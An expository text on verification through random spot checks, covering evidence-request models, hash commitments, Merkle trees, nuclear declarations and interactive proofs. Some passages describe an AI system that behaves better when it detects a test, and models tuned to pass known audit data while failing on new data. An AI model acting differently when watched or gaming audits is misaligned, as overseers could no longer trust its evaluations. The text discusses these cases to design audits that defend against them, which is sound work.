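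Glazer and Rubinstein proved in 2006 that randomizing the final decision does not help, so the random choice has to concern the question. Suppose a static rule accepts some items with probabilities between 0 and 1. Consider the states in which the best the agent can get is the lowest of these probabilities. If accept states make up at least half of their combined probability, the tester can raise the acceptance probability to the next level it uses without erring more often. Otherwise the tester can lower it to zero. Repeating this step produces a rule that has no random decisions and is at least as good.

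An arbitrary restriction on which evidence counts can partly replace random questions. In another of their examples, five independent facts each support the agent's case with probability 1/2. The tester wants to accept if at least three do, but the agent can present only two. If the tester accepts any two supporting facts, it errs with probability 10/32. It can lower this to 4/32 by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two and requiring two supporting facts from the same group. An agent with at least three supporting facts can always meet this requirement, so the tester errs only when the agent has exactly two and they are in the same group.

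A second round reduces the tester's error in this case. In Sher's program, the tester asks the agent to name three supporting facts, then demands proof of two of them, chosen at random. An agent with only two supporting facts has to invent the third, and it goes undetected with probability 1/3. There are ten such states, so the error is (10/3)/32, or about 10.4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the best grouping.

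How much random questions help also depends on what the agent has to establish. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper, a lawyer wants his client released because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness independently gives one of ten equally likely versions of events, and the judge asks the lawyer what both witnesses said, then investigates one at random. The two versions match in 10 of the 100 possible combinations. In those cases, the lawyer can claim a contradiction by misreporting one witness, and the judge investigates the other witness half of the time, so the judge errs with probability 5/100. Under the best rule without random questions, the judge errs with probability 9/100.

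If the lawyer must instead show that the witnesses agree, random questions are useless. He might now lie in 90 of the 100 combinations, and half of the lies would succeed. The judge does best to refuse every such request without investigating, which is wrong in the other 10.

When there are two aspects and the tester can check one, choosing the better of two simple policies keeps the probability of error to 1/3 or less. Refusing everyone errs with probability δ, where δ is the probability that the state is an accept state. Checking a random aspect errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two values is never above 1/3.

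Cryptographers rely on the same unpredictability when they open committed records at random or send a prover challenges it cannot foresee.

### When there is an obvious question

Sher identifies a condition, *foresight*, under which the best static rule is as good as the best dynamic rule. It requires that in every accept state *x*, the agent has an item that is at least as hard to forge as any other, meaning that any agent in a reject state that could produce it could also produce every other item available in *x*. Asking for a different item would therefore never exclude a liar who could produce this one, so the tester loses nothing if the agent can foresee the request.

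The three logs violate foresight. An agent that passed the first two checks has logs 1 and 2. If an agent claims to have passed both, asking for log 1 would expose a liar that passed only the second check, but not one that passed only the first. Asking for log 2 would do the reverse, so neither log is the obvious one to ask for.

The result would be different if each check could pass only when the previous one had. An agent would then have log 2 exactly when it had at least two passes, so the tester could ask for log 2 and never be wrong.

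Even with foresight, the obvious item may not be convincing, because many agents in reject states may also have it. Sher finds the best rule by treating the states as a network of pipes. Each accept state supplies flow equal to its probability, and each reject state can absorb flow equal to its own. A pipe connects an accept state to a reject state if agents in the reject state can produce everything available in the accept state. The tester cannot tell agents in the two states apart, so it must be wrong about one group or the other. The maximum flow through the network equals the lowest possible probability of error. For example, if an accept state has probability 0.3 and its only pipe leads to a reject state with probability 0.2, the tester should accept agents in both states and be wrong with probability 0.2.

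A static rule can be the best available even when foresight fails. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 paper, two aspects are each scored from 1 to 5, with all scores equally likely, and the tester wants to accept if the total is at least 7. An agent with two 4s has no obvious item to show, because whichever 4 it shows, an agent with a 4 on that aspect and a 1 on the other could show the same thing. The tester still can't do better than accepting anyone who shows a 5, which is wrong in 5 of the 25 states.

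Without foresight, the second round can also make the tester's own problem easier. The best dynamic rule comes from a linear program, but a static rule forces a yes or no for each item, and Sher proves that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A tester that accepts everyone or refuses everyone, whichever is right more often, decides correctly at least half as often as under the best static rule. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) shows that no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more than that in every case, assuming the famous computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP.

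### Whether the tester must bind itself

The tester's random questions work only if agents expect them, but Sher proves that the tester doesn't need a binding policy. Every problem of this kind with a finite number of states has an equilibrium without a binding policy in which the tester errs no more often than under the best dynamic rule. Glazer and Rubinstein had proved this in 2004 for problems with two aspects, of which the tester can check one.

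In this equilibrium of the three-log example, agents with at least two passes tell the truth. An agent with one pass names that check and one of the other two, chosen by a fair coin flip. An agent with no passes has nothing to gain from lying, and we can assume it admits having none.

Suppose an agent tells the tester that it passed the first two checks and failed the third. The claim is true with probability 1/2. The other two possibilities, that the agent passed only the first check or only the second, have probability 1/4 each. If the tester approves or refuses at once, it will be wrong half of the time. Asking for the log of either the first or the second check reduces this to a quarter. If the agent produces the log, the odds are two to one that its claim is true, so the tester wants to approve. If the agent cannot produce the log, it has lied.

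Since both logs are equally useful, the tester is willing to toss a coin between them, which makes an agent with one pass indifferent between its two possible lies. If every agent that passed only the first check claimed the first and second, and every agent that passed only the second claimed the second and third, the tester would open log 2 after the first of these claims. The agents would then want to change their claims. Sher uses the *dual* of his program, a companion problem with the same optimal value, to calculate how agents must mix their lies.

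The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the tester and the agents will reach it. Hoefer and colleagues show that in the one-round version of the game, the tester may be right only half as often in the worst equilibrium as under the best binding policy. In the second round, the tester also has no reason of its own to toss a fair coin after hearing a claim, rather than open whichever log is more convenient. If agents can predict its choice, the error rises again. A binding policy, such as a public lottery for every request, would prevent that.

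### When one-shot rules fall short

In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) study more generally when a second round is needed in *mechanisms*, which are rules that determine an outcome from what one or more parties say and show. One-shot mechanisms are enough if the evidence satisfies *evidentiary normality*. In a setting like Sher's, this means that in every state the agent has one item that proves at least as much as any other it could show. If the agent can present everything it has, the complete file is such an item. When normality fails, the designer may need a dynamic mechanism, but three stages are always enough.

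Sher's claim, request and reply are a special case of these three stages. His condition for doing without them, foresight, is less demanding than Bull and Watson's normality because it concerns only what agents in accept states can show and which liars could show it too. Bull and Watson's result is stronger, since under normality a one-shot mechanism can achieve anything a dynamic one can, while under foresight it can only match the dynamic rule that is best for the tester. Sher's main contribution is to treat random requests as the source of the difference between dynamic and one-shot mechanisms, which Bull and Watson do not consider.

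Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, likewise trace the failure of one-shot mechanisms to limits on combining messages. A one-shot mechanism is enough if an agent can send any combination of the messages available to it, but may not be if some combinations are impossible, such as two logs when there is time for one. In that case, a designer that has a punishment for each agent can let the agents choose from a menu of rules and then have a mediator ask them for particular messages. Without such punishments, the designer can achieve more by having the agents reveal their evidence gradually, which Deneckere and Severinov offer as a foundation for a theory of debate. In Sher's model, refusal is the worst outcome for the agent in every state and can serve as the punishment, which helps explain why one request is enough.

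### Learning everything from one test

Even the best rule for the three logs leads to errors. In some other problems, a tester that can check only one fact can learn the entire state. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a firm that wants to know a programming candidate's mathematics and coding scores, each between 0 and 1, but can give only one test. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the sum of her scores is as high as possible.

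If the firm chooses the test in advance, it learns one score and nothing about the other. If the candidate chooses, she takes the test in her stronger subject, and the firm also learns that her other score is lower. To learn both scores exactly, the firm asks her what share of her total comes from mathematics. It then gives the mathematics test with a probability equal to that share and the coding test otherwise.

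Suppose she would score 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding. Her honest answer is 75 percent. If the firm tests mathematics and observes 0.6, it infers a total of 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. If it tests coding and observes 0.2, it infers 0.2/0.25, which is also 0.8.

If she says 50 percent instead, the firm infers a total of 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.4 after a coding test. Each test is equally likely, so the average is still 0.8. In general, if her scores are *x* and *y* and she reports a share *p*, the firm's average estimate is

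*p*(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *p*)(*y*/(1 − *p*)) = *x* + *y*.

A candidate cannot gain by lying, whatever share she reports. If she dislikes risk, she would strictly prefer to tell the truth, because honesty gives her 0.8 for certain, while lying makes her payoff uncertain.

The method depends on how the reward varies with the two scores. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be what the candidate receives if the firm believes her scores are *x* and *y*, with *V*(0, 0) = 0. Suppose the firm tests mathematics with probability *p* after hearing this claim and pays nothing if it detects a lie. A candidate with a mathematics score of *x* and no coding ability could make the same claim and collect *V*(*x*, *y*) with probability *p*. To deter her, the firm needs *pV*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *V*(*x*, 0). To deter a candidate who can only code, it needs (1 − *p*)*V*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *V*(0, *y*). A suitable *p* exists only if

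*V*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *V*(*x*, 0) + *V*(0, *y*).

Carroll and Egorov prove that, with two scores, the firm can learn everything if and only if this inequality holds for every pair of scores. It always holds if the skills are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. It fails if they are complements. For example, if the reward is the lower of the two scores, a candidate with scores of 0 and 1 would gain from any chance of passing for someone with two 1s. The firm would have to test mathematics every time to deter her, but coding every time to deter a candidate with scores of 1 and 0.

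Carroll and Egorov extend these results to any number of dimensions, which explains why the three logs leave some error. The passes are complements because approval requires two of them, so either one alone has no value.

Suppose the tester instead paid one unit for each pass it believed. It could ask which checks had passed, open one of the named logs at random, and pay for all the named checks if the agent produced that log and nothing otherwise. An agent with only one pass would receive two units half the time if it named two checks, and three units a third of the time if it named all three. Either way it would average one unit, the same as for telling the truth. The tester could therefore learn all three results by opening one log.

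### Punishing a detected lie

Paying nothing after detecting a lie can be harsher than the evidence warrants. If a candidate claims a coding score of 0.8 and the test shows 0.5, the firm treats her as if she had no ability in either subject, even though it has just seen that she has some. Carroll and Egorov suggest that a firm may refuse to hire anyone it catches lying, or that an insurer may not have to pay any part of a claim once it shows that one part was false.

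If the firm must believe the test result, it can assume the worst only about the untested score. It can still learn everything if the skills are substitutes or if the reward is a simple sum, and it still cannot if the skills are strict complements. Between these cases, whether the firm can learn everything can depend on its power to punish.

Suppose a firm pays 5 to anyone competent in at least one subject and 10 to anyone excellent in both. A candidate who is excellent in mathematics but only competent in coding should receive 5. She claims to be excellent in both, and the firm tests each subject with probability 1/2. If the firm pays nothing for a detected lie, she averages 5, the same as if she told the truth. If it must pay her according to the coding test result, she receives 5 even when caught, so she averages 7.5 and prefers to lie. The firm could deter her by always testing coding,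 but that would not deter a candidate with the opposite strengths.

Punishment also makes the method fragile, because a candidate who is slightly mistaken about her own coding score would look like a liar and lose everything. Asking only for the share that comes from mathematics avoids this. Any positive test score is compatible with any share strictly between 0 and 1, so the firm never detects a lie that it would have to punish, and a small mistake by the candidate causes only a small error in the firm's estimate. Carroll and Egorov show that a generalized version of this method works for most rewards in which the skills are substitutes.

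Asking for a share also gives the firm a reason to carry out the test. A firm that has heard only the share still does not know how good the candidate is, so it has to test her to find out. If she instead states both scores and the firm expects her to be honest, it believes it already knows them. It would then rather skip the test if testing costs even a little, and candidates who foresee this have no reason to be honest. To prevent this, the firm would need a binding policy of testing anyway.

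## Cryptographic commitments to answers not yet revealed

Under the dynamic rules described so far, the tester hears the agent's whole claim before choosing what to check. Some agents would be harmed by revealing that much. A country may be willing to show inspectors its missile sites one at a time, but not to give them a map of every site. An examiner who publishes every question can no longer use the exam. Cryptography lets such an agent fix its answers before revealing them. The agent first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes a message without revealing it. The later *opening* reveals the message, along with the data others need to check it against the string.

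### Binding and hiding

To commit to a message *m*, the agent picks a random value *r* and publishes the string *c* = Commit(*m*, *r*). To open the commitment, the agent reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*. A commitment scheme needs two properties:

- *Binding*: the agent cannot feasibly find two different messages that open the same string.
- *Hiding*: nobody can feasibly learn anything about the message from the string alone.

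No commitment scheme can both prevent an agent with unlimited computing power from changing its answer and prevent a tester with unlimited computing power from learning it early. If two messages could have produced the commitment string, the agent could find both and decide later which one to reveal. Otherwise, the tester could find the only message that produces it. Every scheme therefore relies on some calculation being too long for at least one side to carry out.

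### Building a commitment from a hash function

A *hash function* turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used function SHA-256. The same message always gives the same string, and a small change to the message gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work out an unknown message from its hash.

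Suppose the agent with three product checks publishes the hash of "pass, fail, pass". The agent can no longer change its answer, but the answer isn't secret. There are only eight possible sets of results, so the tester can hash all eight and see which one matches. The tester doesn't need to reverse the hash function to do this. To prevent it, the agent hashes a random value along with the message:

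*c* = H(*r*, *m*).

If *r* is 256 random bits, the tester would have to try each of the eight results with each of 2²⁵⁶ random values. Once the agent reveals *r*, checking the commitment takes one calculation.

The agent needs a new random value for each record. If it reused one value, all the passes would have one hash and all the failures another, so opening one record would reveal the rest. The random value must also be long. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, propose that a country publish a hash for each of its empty missile silos, made from the silo's name and a long random number. The random numbers in their worked example have only ten digits. With 300 silos on the public list, an observer could decode every hash with at most 3 trillion guesses, which a modern graphics card could make within minutes. A real declaration would need random numbers closer in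 length to the 256 bits per record that Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*.

To break the binding property, the agent would need to find two different messages, each with its own random value, that give the same hash. By trial and error, this would take about 2¹²⁸ calculations for a 256-bit hash, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion calculations per second. If the length of the random value is not fixed, the agent could cheat more easily by moving the boundary between the random value and the message, so that the same string opens as two different messages.

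### Opening one record without the others

An agent with many records can combine their commitments into a single string with a *Merkle tree*. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, illustrate this with a country that declares four military sites. The country hashes each site's record with its own random value, which gives four strings, *h*₁ to *h*₄. It then hashes them in pairs:

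*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄).

Finally, it hashes these two strings together to get the *root*, H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), and publishes only that.

To open the record of Site 4, the country reveals the record, its random value, and the strings *h*₃ and *h*₁₂. An inspector calculates *h*₄ from the record and its random value, then *h*₃₄ from *h*₃ and *h*₄, then the root from *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄. If the result matches the published root, the record belonged to the original declaration. The inspector also sees *h*₃ and *h*₁₂, but the random values used to calculate them keep the other three records secret.

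Each level of the tree has half as many strings as the one below it, so an opening stays short even when the tree is large. An opening includes 10 extra strings for 1,000 records and 20 for a million.

### Commit, challenge, open

A spot check with commitments has three steps:

1. *Commit*: the agent publishes the root of a tree that contains all of its records.
2. *Challenge*: the tester, or a public source of random numbers, picks the records to open.
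3. *Open*: the agent opens those records, and the tester checks each one against the root and then against the facts.

If the challenge comes before the commitment, the agent can write true records for the items it will have to open and false ones for the rest, and it will pass every time. If the agent opens records before it receives a challenge, it chooses what the tester sees, which amounts to a static rule. The challenge must also be unpredictable, as with requests for evidence.

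If there is a long delay between the challenge and the opening, the agent may be able to change the facts even though it can't change the record. Patton and Podvig want a country to prove that a randomly chosen silo is empty by letting commercial satellites photograph it, with the silo drawn the day before. They estimate that removing the front section of a missile takes at least several hours and removing the rest takes several more, and conclude that a day's notice is too short to empty a silo. But by these estimates a crew might finish both jobs within a day, so a shorter notice would be safer.

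If the tester picks the records privately, outsiders have to trust that it picked them at random and did not help the agent. Karamuk and colleagues instead use a *randomness beacon*, a network of independent operators that jointly publish a new random number every three seconds. The agent sends its commitment to several servers, which record when it arrives. A beacon number published a few seconds later determines which records are picked. The agent could backdate a commitment only if every server the tester relies on helped it. Patton and Podvig suggest using either the EuroMillions lottery draws or a University of Chile beacon based on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.

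The order of the steps matters when certifying AI models. A company may want to prove that its model is accurate without showing it to anyone. It can commit to the model and then use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes a statement without revealing anything else, to show that the committed model performs well on an auditor's test data. The commitment prevents the company from switching models after the audit. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often know the test data before they commit, so they can prepare a model that does well on those data and badly elsewhere. In one of the paper's experiments, a model could pass with over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data and reach less than 30 percent on new data of the same kind.

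The cryptography works as intended in these cases. It proves a true statement about the test data, but the customer wants to know how the model will behave on other data. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, though three of those are vulnerable only if the auditor uses public data, which their descriptions suggest. To prevent this, the auditor needs test data that are independent of the model and its training data. The data must also be new for each audit, because the company learns something about the old data each time. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking how a provider trained an AI model, follows the safe order by randomly choosing which intervals of the training to check only after the provider has completed training and posted its commitments.

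Testers can make commitments too. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, considers an AI system that behaves better when it detects a test. The auditor randomly selects which of the system's future cases to examine and publishes a commitment to that list before the first case arrives. The commitment's hiding property keeps the list secret from the system, and its binding property prevents the auditor from switching cases after seeing the outcomes. The method requires that an independent party can judge the outcomes afterwards and that the system cannot detect the judging while it works. deVadoss tested the idea only in simulations with artificial data.

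### The chance of missing every false record

Suppose the agent has committed to *N* records, of which *k* are false, and the tester opens *m* of them at random. Write C(*N*, *m*) for the number of different sets of *m* records that the tester could choose. All of these sets are equally likely, and C(*N* − *k*, *m*) of them contain only true records. The tester therefore misses every false record with probability

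C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*).

If 10 of 1,000 records are false and the tester opens 100, the probability that it opens none of the false ones is about 0.35. This is approximately 0.9^10, because each false record has a 90 percent chance of staying closed. The result therefore depends mainly on the share of records opened and the number of false ones. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that when the tester opens a tenth of the records, it finds at least one of ten false ones with probability 0.653 if there are 1,000 records and 0.651 if there are 10,000.

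Even a tester that often misses the false records can deter an agent if it can punish the ones it finds. Let *q* be the probability that the agent escapes, *b* its gain if it does, and *P* the penalty if the tester catches it. Compared with telling the truth, lying brings the agent *qb* − (1 − *q*)*P* on average. It does not pay if

*P* ≥ *bq*/(1 − *q*).

With *q* at about 0.35, a penalty of about 0.53*b* is enough. The table gives the result for other numbers of false records, where *b* is the agent's total gain from them.

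| False records among 1,000 | Chance that 100 random openings miss them all | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9*b* |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.4*b* |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.53*b* |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.0045*b* |

A spot check is good at detecting widespread falsehood but poor at detecting a single false record. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten false records, the tester must open 258 of the 1,000. If only one record is false, it must open 950. A small sample is therefore unlikely to deter an agent that needs only one lie, such as a country with one secret factory, unless the penalty is large.

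The calculation assumes that an agent loses the gain when the tester catches it. If the agent keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty for ten false records must be 1.53*b*. The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every false record it opens. If the tester recognises only half of them, the agent escapes with probability 0.60, and the penalty must rise to about 1.5*b* even if the agent loses the gain when caught.

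### Commitments and dated statements

An agent could also fix its answer by publishing it with a date. This would bind the agent as well as a commitment does, because everyone could later see what it had said, but it would immediately reveal the answer to the tester and the agent's rivals. A sealed envelope left with a notary would keep the answer secret, but everyone would have to trust the notary not to open it or swap it for another. A commitment doesn't need a notary, because the agent can publish the commitment string and hold on to the message.

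Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes a ledger of hash commitments for security flaws that its models have found in software. Openly describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but the hash lets the company prove later that it had described the flaw by a certain date. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions in mathematics as a test for AI systems and kept their own answers encrypted until 13 February.

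Publishing a commitment string proves that it existed by a certain date, but the agent could have made it years earlier from information that is now out of date. Philippe and colleagues therefore have the inspectors give the country a random number to include in the message it hashes. The country must have made the commitment after receiving the number, since it could not have known the number in advance.

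### A nuclear declaration in stages

Philippe and colleagues apply their method to North Korea. The United States had asked the country to declare all its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities early on. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the declaration could serve as a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korean diplomats could bring a single string, written on a piece of paper, to the first meeting. The string would commit them to a complete declaration without revealing the location of any site to the Americans.

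To construct the string, the country lays a grid over its map with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. The grid has 151,200 points, and each has its own place in a Merkle tree. For each point, the country commits either to information about a site or to the statement that no site exists there. Philippe and colleagues expect 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all points have no site. A point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, determine its place in the tree, with each digit specifying a left or right turn. The country therefore cannot list a location twice or give two answers about it, and opening the commitment for one point takes 18 extra strings.

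Each record also has layers that the country can open at different times. The outer layer contains the facility's type, location and status, and a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer contains the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors could first learn that a site stores weapons and then, shortly before a visit, learn how many, though the country would have committed to that number at the start.

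In the first phase, North Korea would stop producing weapons material and agree not to move anything between sites. It would then open the records one by one as negotiations progressed. Inspectors would visit each site, compare it with its record and attach tags to the items they counted. Each successful visit would raise their confidence in the records still closed.

How much a successful visit should raise the inspectors' confidence depends on who chooses the sites. Suppose there are 150 sites and the records of 15 are false. If the inspectors visit 15 sites at random, they miss all the false records with probability 0.19. If North Korea chooses the order, it can leave the false records until last, and 135 successful visits would prove nothing about the remaining 15. Philippe and colleagues note that random choice would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea may prefer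 to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

To allow random selection, the country would have to commit to a numbered list of its sites as well as the map. The inspectors would draw from that list, because a random grid point would be empty about 999 times in 1,000.

Philippe and colleagues rely on *challenge inspections* to detect sites that the country has left out. If the United States suspects activity at a location, it sends North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the entry for that location. An inspection can wait if the entry lists a site, but if the entry is empty, inspectors must visit to establish that nothing forbidden is going on there. North Korea cannot add a site after receiving the coordinates, so leaving one out is risky. But the method only works for locations that the United States already suspects, and asking about a location reveals that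 suspicion to North Korea.

A declaration of this kind may have to stay secret for decades, and hash functions can weaken over time. Researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, as experts had expected for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays binding as long as one of them remains secure, and making new commitments if doubts arise. New commitments would not restore lost secrecy, however, because an adversary could keep the original string and decode it if a method ever appeared.

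*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed an earlier version. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combined commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads. Patton and Podvig adapted the idea for a country that acts alone, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. The country has 300 silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It commits to a list of 200 empty silos, and every six months a public random number determines which one it shows to satellites.

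If the country secretly kept 150 missiles, its list would have to include 50 occupied silos, and each demonstration would have a 1/4 chance of exposing it. After eight demonstrations over four years, it would have a 10% chance of having escaped detection, provided it did not move missiles out of the way. But the country could avoid this risk by listing 50 of its 150 truly empty silos twice, so that every silo on the list was empty. As a precaution, Patton and Podvig propose opening two entries each time and showing only one of the two silos. This is a weak safeguard because the two entries would name the same silo only about once in 400 demonstrations. Observers could also compare entries from different years if the country kept the same list, but the proposal allows it to make a new one at any time.

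The country could rule out duplicates by giving each silo a single place in a tree, as Philippe and colleagues do with points on a map. But a random draw would then sometimes pick an occupied silo and reveal where a missile is.

### False and missing records

A commitment is a claim in the sense used earlier, because an agent can commit to any message in any state. Binding stops the agent from changing a false record but does not make the record true. Karamuk and colleagues point out that an agent can even commit to the hash of data it has not yet written, although it will fail if the tester selects that item. To learn whether a record is true, the tester must compare it with something else, such as a silo, a log or a repeated measurement.

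A commitment does not prove that the agent included everything. Suppose an agent ran 1,000 checks and 10 failed. It could commit to the 990 passes and leave out the failures, and every record it opened would be true. The tester could detect the omission only if it knew from another source, such as serial numbers or invoices, how many checks there should be. Karamuk and colleagues leave completeness to a separate procedure, and note that auditing standards and election audits do the same.

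In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit in a system that logs what AI programs do as they use other software. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the system regularly publishes the root of a tree of recent entries. Anyone who later edits, deletes or reorders published entries leaves a detectable mismatch. But the system does not guarantee that every action reaches the log, and anyone who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on.

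### A perfect forecast from 1,024 commitments

An agent claims it can predict the results of ten future pass/fail checks. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of results. Before the checks, the agent publishes a commitment to each sequence under a different name. Afterwards, it opens only the correct one. The tester, who doesn't know that the agent made the other commitments, sees a perfect forecast committed to in advance, which a single random guess would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing.

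Although each of these commitments is binding, the set as a whole doesn't commit the agent to any particular answer. The hiding property helps the agent, because nobody can tell that the other 1,023 strings contradict the one it opened. A computer can produce all of the strings in a fraction of a second.

An agent can use the same trick against a random spot check. It commits to the same records several times, for example in a different order or with new random values, and each commitment leads to a different sample. It then shows the tester only a commitment whose sample avoids the false records. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that five secret attempts raise the probability that an agent with 10 false records among 1,000 escapes from 0.35 to 0.88. The penalty needed to deter the agent rises from 0.53*b* to about 7.4*b*.

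The most direct remedy is to allow only one commitment. In the protocol of Karamuk and colleagues, the tester and the agent agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts a single commitment under that name. The tester requires a receipt from every server, so one honest server is enough to stop a second commitment. The protocol fails if the agent can choose another name or pose as somebody else. Anyone can create new cryptographic identities for free, so Karamuk and colleagues intend the protocol for institutions that join by invitation and have one identity each.

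A public log from which nobody can delete entries would expose an agent that published 1,024 commitments under one identity, but only if someone read the log. It would not link entries that the agent made under different identities. Karamuk and colleagues leave such a log for future work. Their servers publish lists of the commitments they hold, but a dishonest server could leave some out.

The tester must also treat a refusal to open as a failure. Otherwise an agent that disliked its sample could abandon the commitment and start again. The beacon number is public, so the agent knows its sample before it has shown the tester anything. It could then blame a broken server for the missing receipt. The protocol therefore has the tester ask the servers directly which commitment they hold under the agreed name. If they hold one, the agent must complete the audit for that commitment or fail.

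This strictness can hurt honest agents. An agent that has lost a random value cannot open its commitment, and the tester cannot distinguish it from one with something to hide. A commitment may also reach some servers too late. When Karamuk and colleagues staggered the arrival times, 14 of 140 commitments failed to reach all three servers in time, even with the better of their two timing methods. All 14 failures occurred when the arrival times were at least 2.5 seconds apart. The tester could reduce failures by honest agents by allowing more time between the commitment and the draw.

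An audit can also be repeated in secret when trusted hardware carries it out. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety tests that run inside a protected part of a computer chip, so outsiders can confirm which AI model was tested and that nobody altered the results. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) applies a similar method to secret program code. The chip signs a certificate that links a hash of the code to the audit result, and customers can check that the program they use comes from the same code.

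Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and show only the favourable certificates. A certificate proves that the code passed one audit, but not that it never failed another. He recommends that customers specify the audit and its settings in advance, so the developer can't search for an easy one. Some audits feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes, and these can give different results each time. Unless the settings also fix the inputs, the developer could repeat the required audit until the code passed.

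## Interactive proofs: how one false answer forces another

The tester needs outside facts to check a committed answer, except sometimes when the claim is mathematical. An agent that makes a false statement about numbers can't copy the answers of an honest agent for whom the statement is true, because no such agent could exist. An *interactive proof* lets a tester expose the false statement by asking questions, even when it couldn't check the whole claim itself.

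Cryptographers call the agent in an interactive proof the prover and the tester the verifier. The agent may have unlimited computing power. The tester has little time, but it can toss coins that the agent cannot predict. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, require the tester to accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the agent follows the procedure, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the agent does. The highest probability that a false claim passes is called the *soundness error*. The tester can make both kinds of error as rare as it likes by repeating the procedure and taking the majority result.

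Suppose an agent claims that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points in one would produce the other. The tester secretly picks one by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which network the tester picked. An agent with enough computing power can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds out of 20 is about one in a million.

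The rounds of that test are independent, so a wrong answer in one has no effect on the next. In the *sumcheck protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, a false answer almost always forces the agent to give another.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 101, for example, only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 109 becomes 8 and 145 becomes 44. This leaves 101 numbers, from 0 to 100, and the tester can pick any of them with equal probability. Since 101 is prime, division by any number except 0 also works. One half is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which becomes 1. Mathematicians call such a number system a *field*.

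A polynomial is an expression such as 3*X* + 2 or *X*² + 5, and its *degree* is the highest power of *X* in it. The protocol depends on the fact that, in a field, two different polynomials of degree at most *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. Two different straight lines, which have degree at most 1, therefore agree at no more than one of the 101 points. This can fail if the modulus is not prime. Modulo 100, the polynomials 10*X* and 0 agree at ten points: 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90.

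### A false sum, step by step

Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + *xy*, a formula that both the agent and the tester know. The agent makes a claim about the sum of *g* over the four inputs where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 7.

An honest agent claims 7. The tester then asks for a polynomial that leaves *x* open and adds up the two values of *y*:

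*g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = *X* + (2*X* + 2) = 3*X* + 2.

The tester checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, which they do, since 2 + 5 = 7. It then picks a random challenge, say 5. The value of the polynomial at 5 is 17, so the agent is now claiming that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 17.

The second round handles *y* the same way. The agent sends *g*(5, *Y*) = 7*Y* + 5, and the tester checks that 5 + 12 = 17. The tester then picks a second challenge, say 20, where the polynomial equals 145, or 44 modulo 101. It uses the formula to calculate *g*(5, 20) itself, gets 5 + 40 + 100 = 145, again 44, and accepts.

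Now suppose the agent claims that the sum is 8. The true polynomial 3*X* + 2 would fail the first check, so the agent must send a different one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, such as 4*X* + 2. The two polynomials agree only at *X* = 0. At the challenge 5, the false one equals 22 and the true one equals 17. The agent must now defend a new false claim, that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 22, by sending another false polynomial.

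| Step | Agent that claims 7 | Agent that claims 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 3*X* + 2 | 4*X* + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 17 | 22 |
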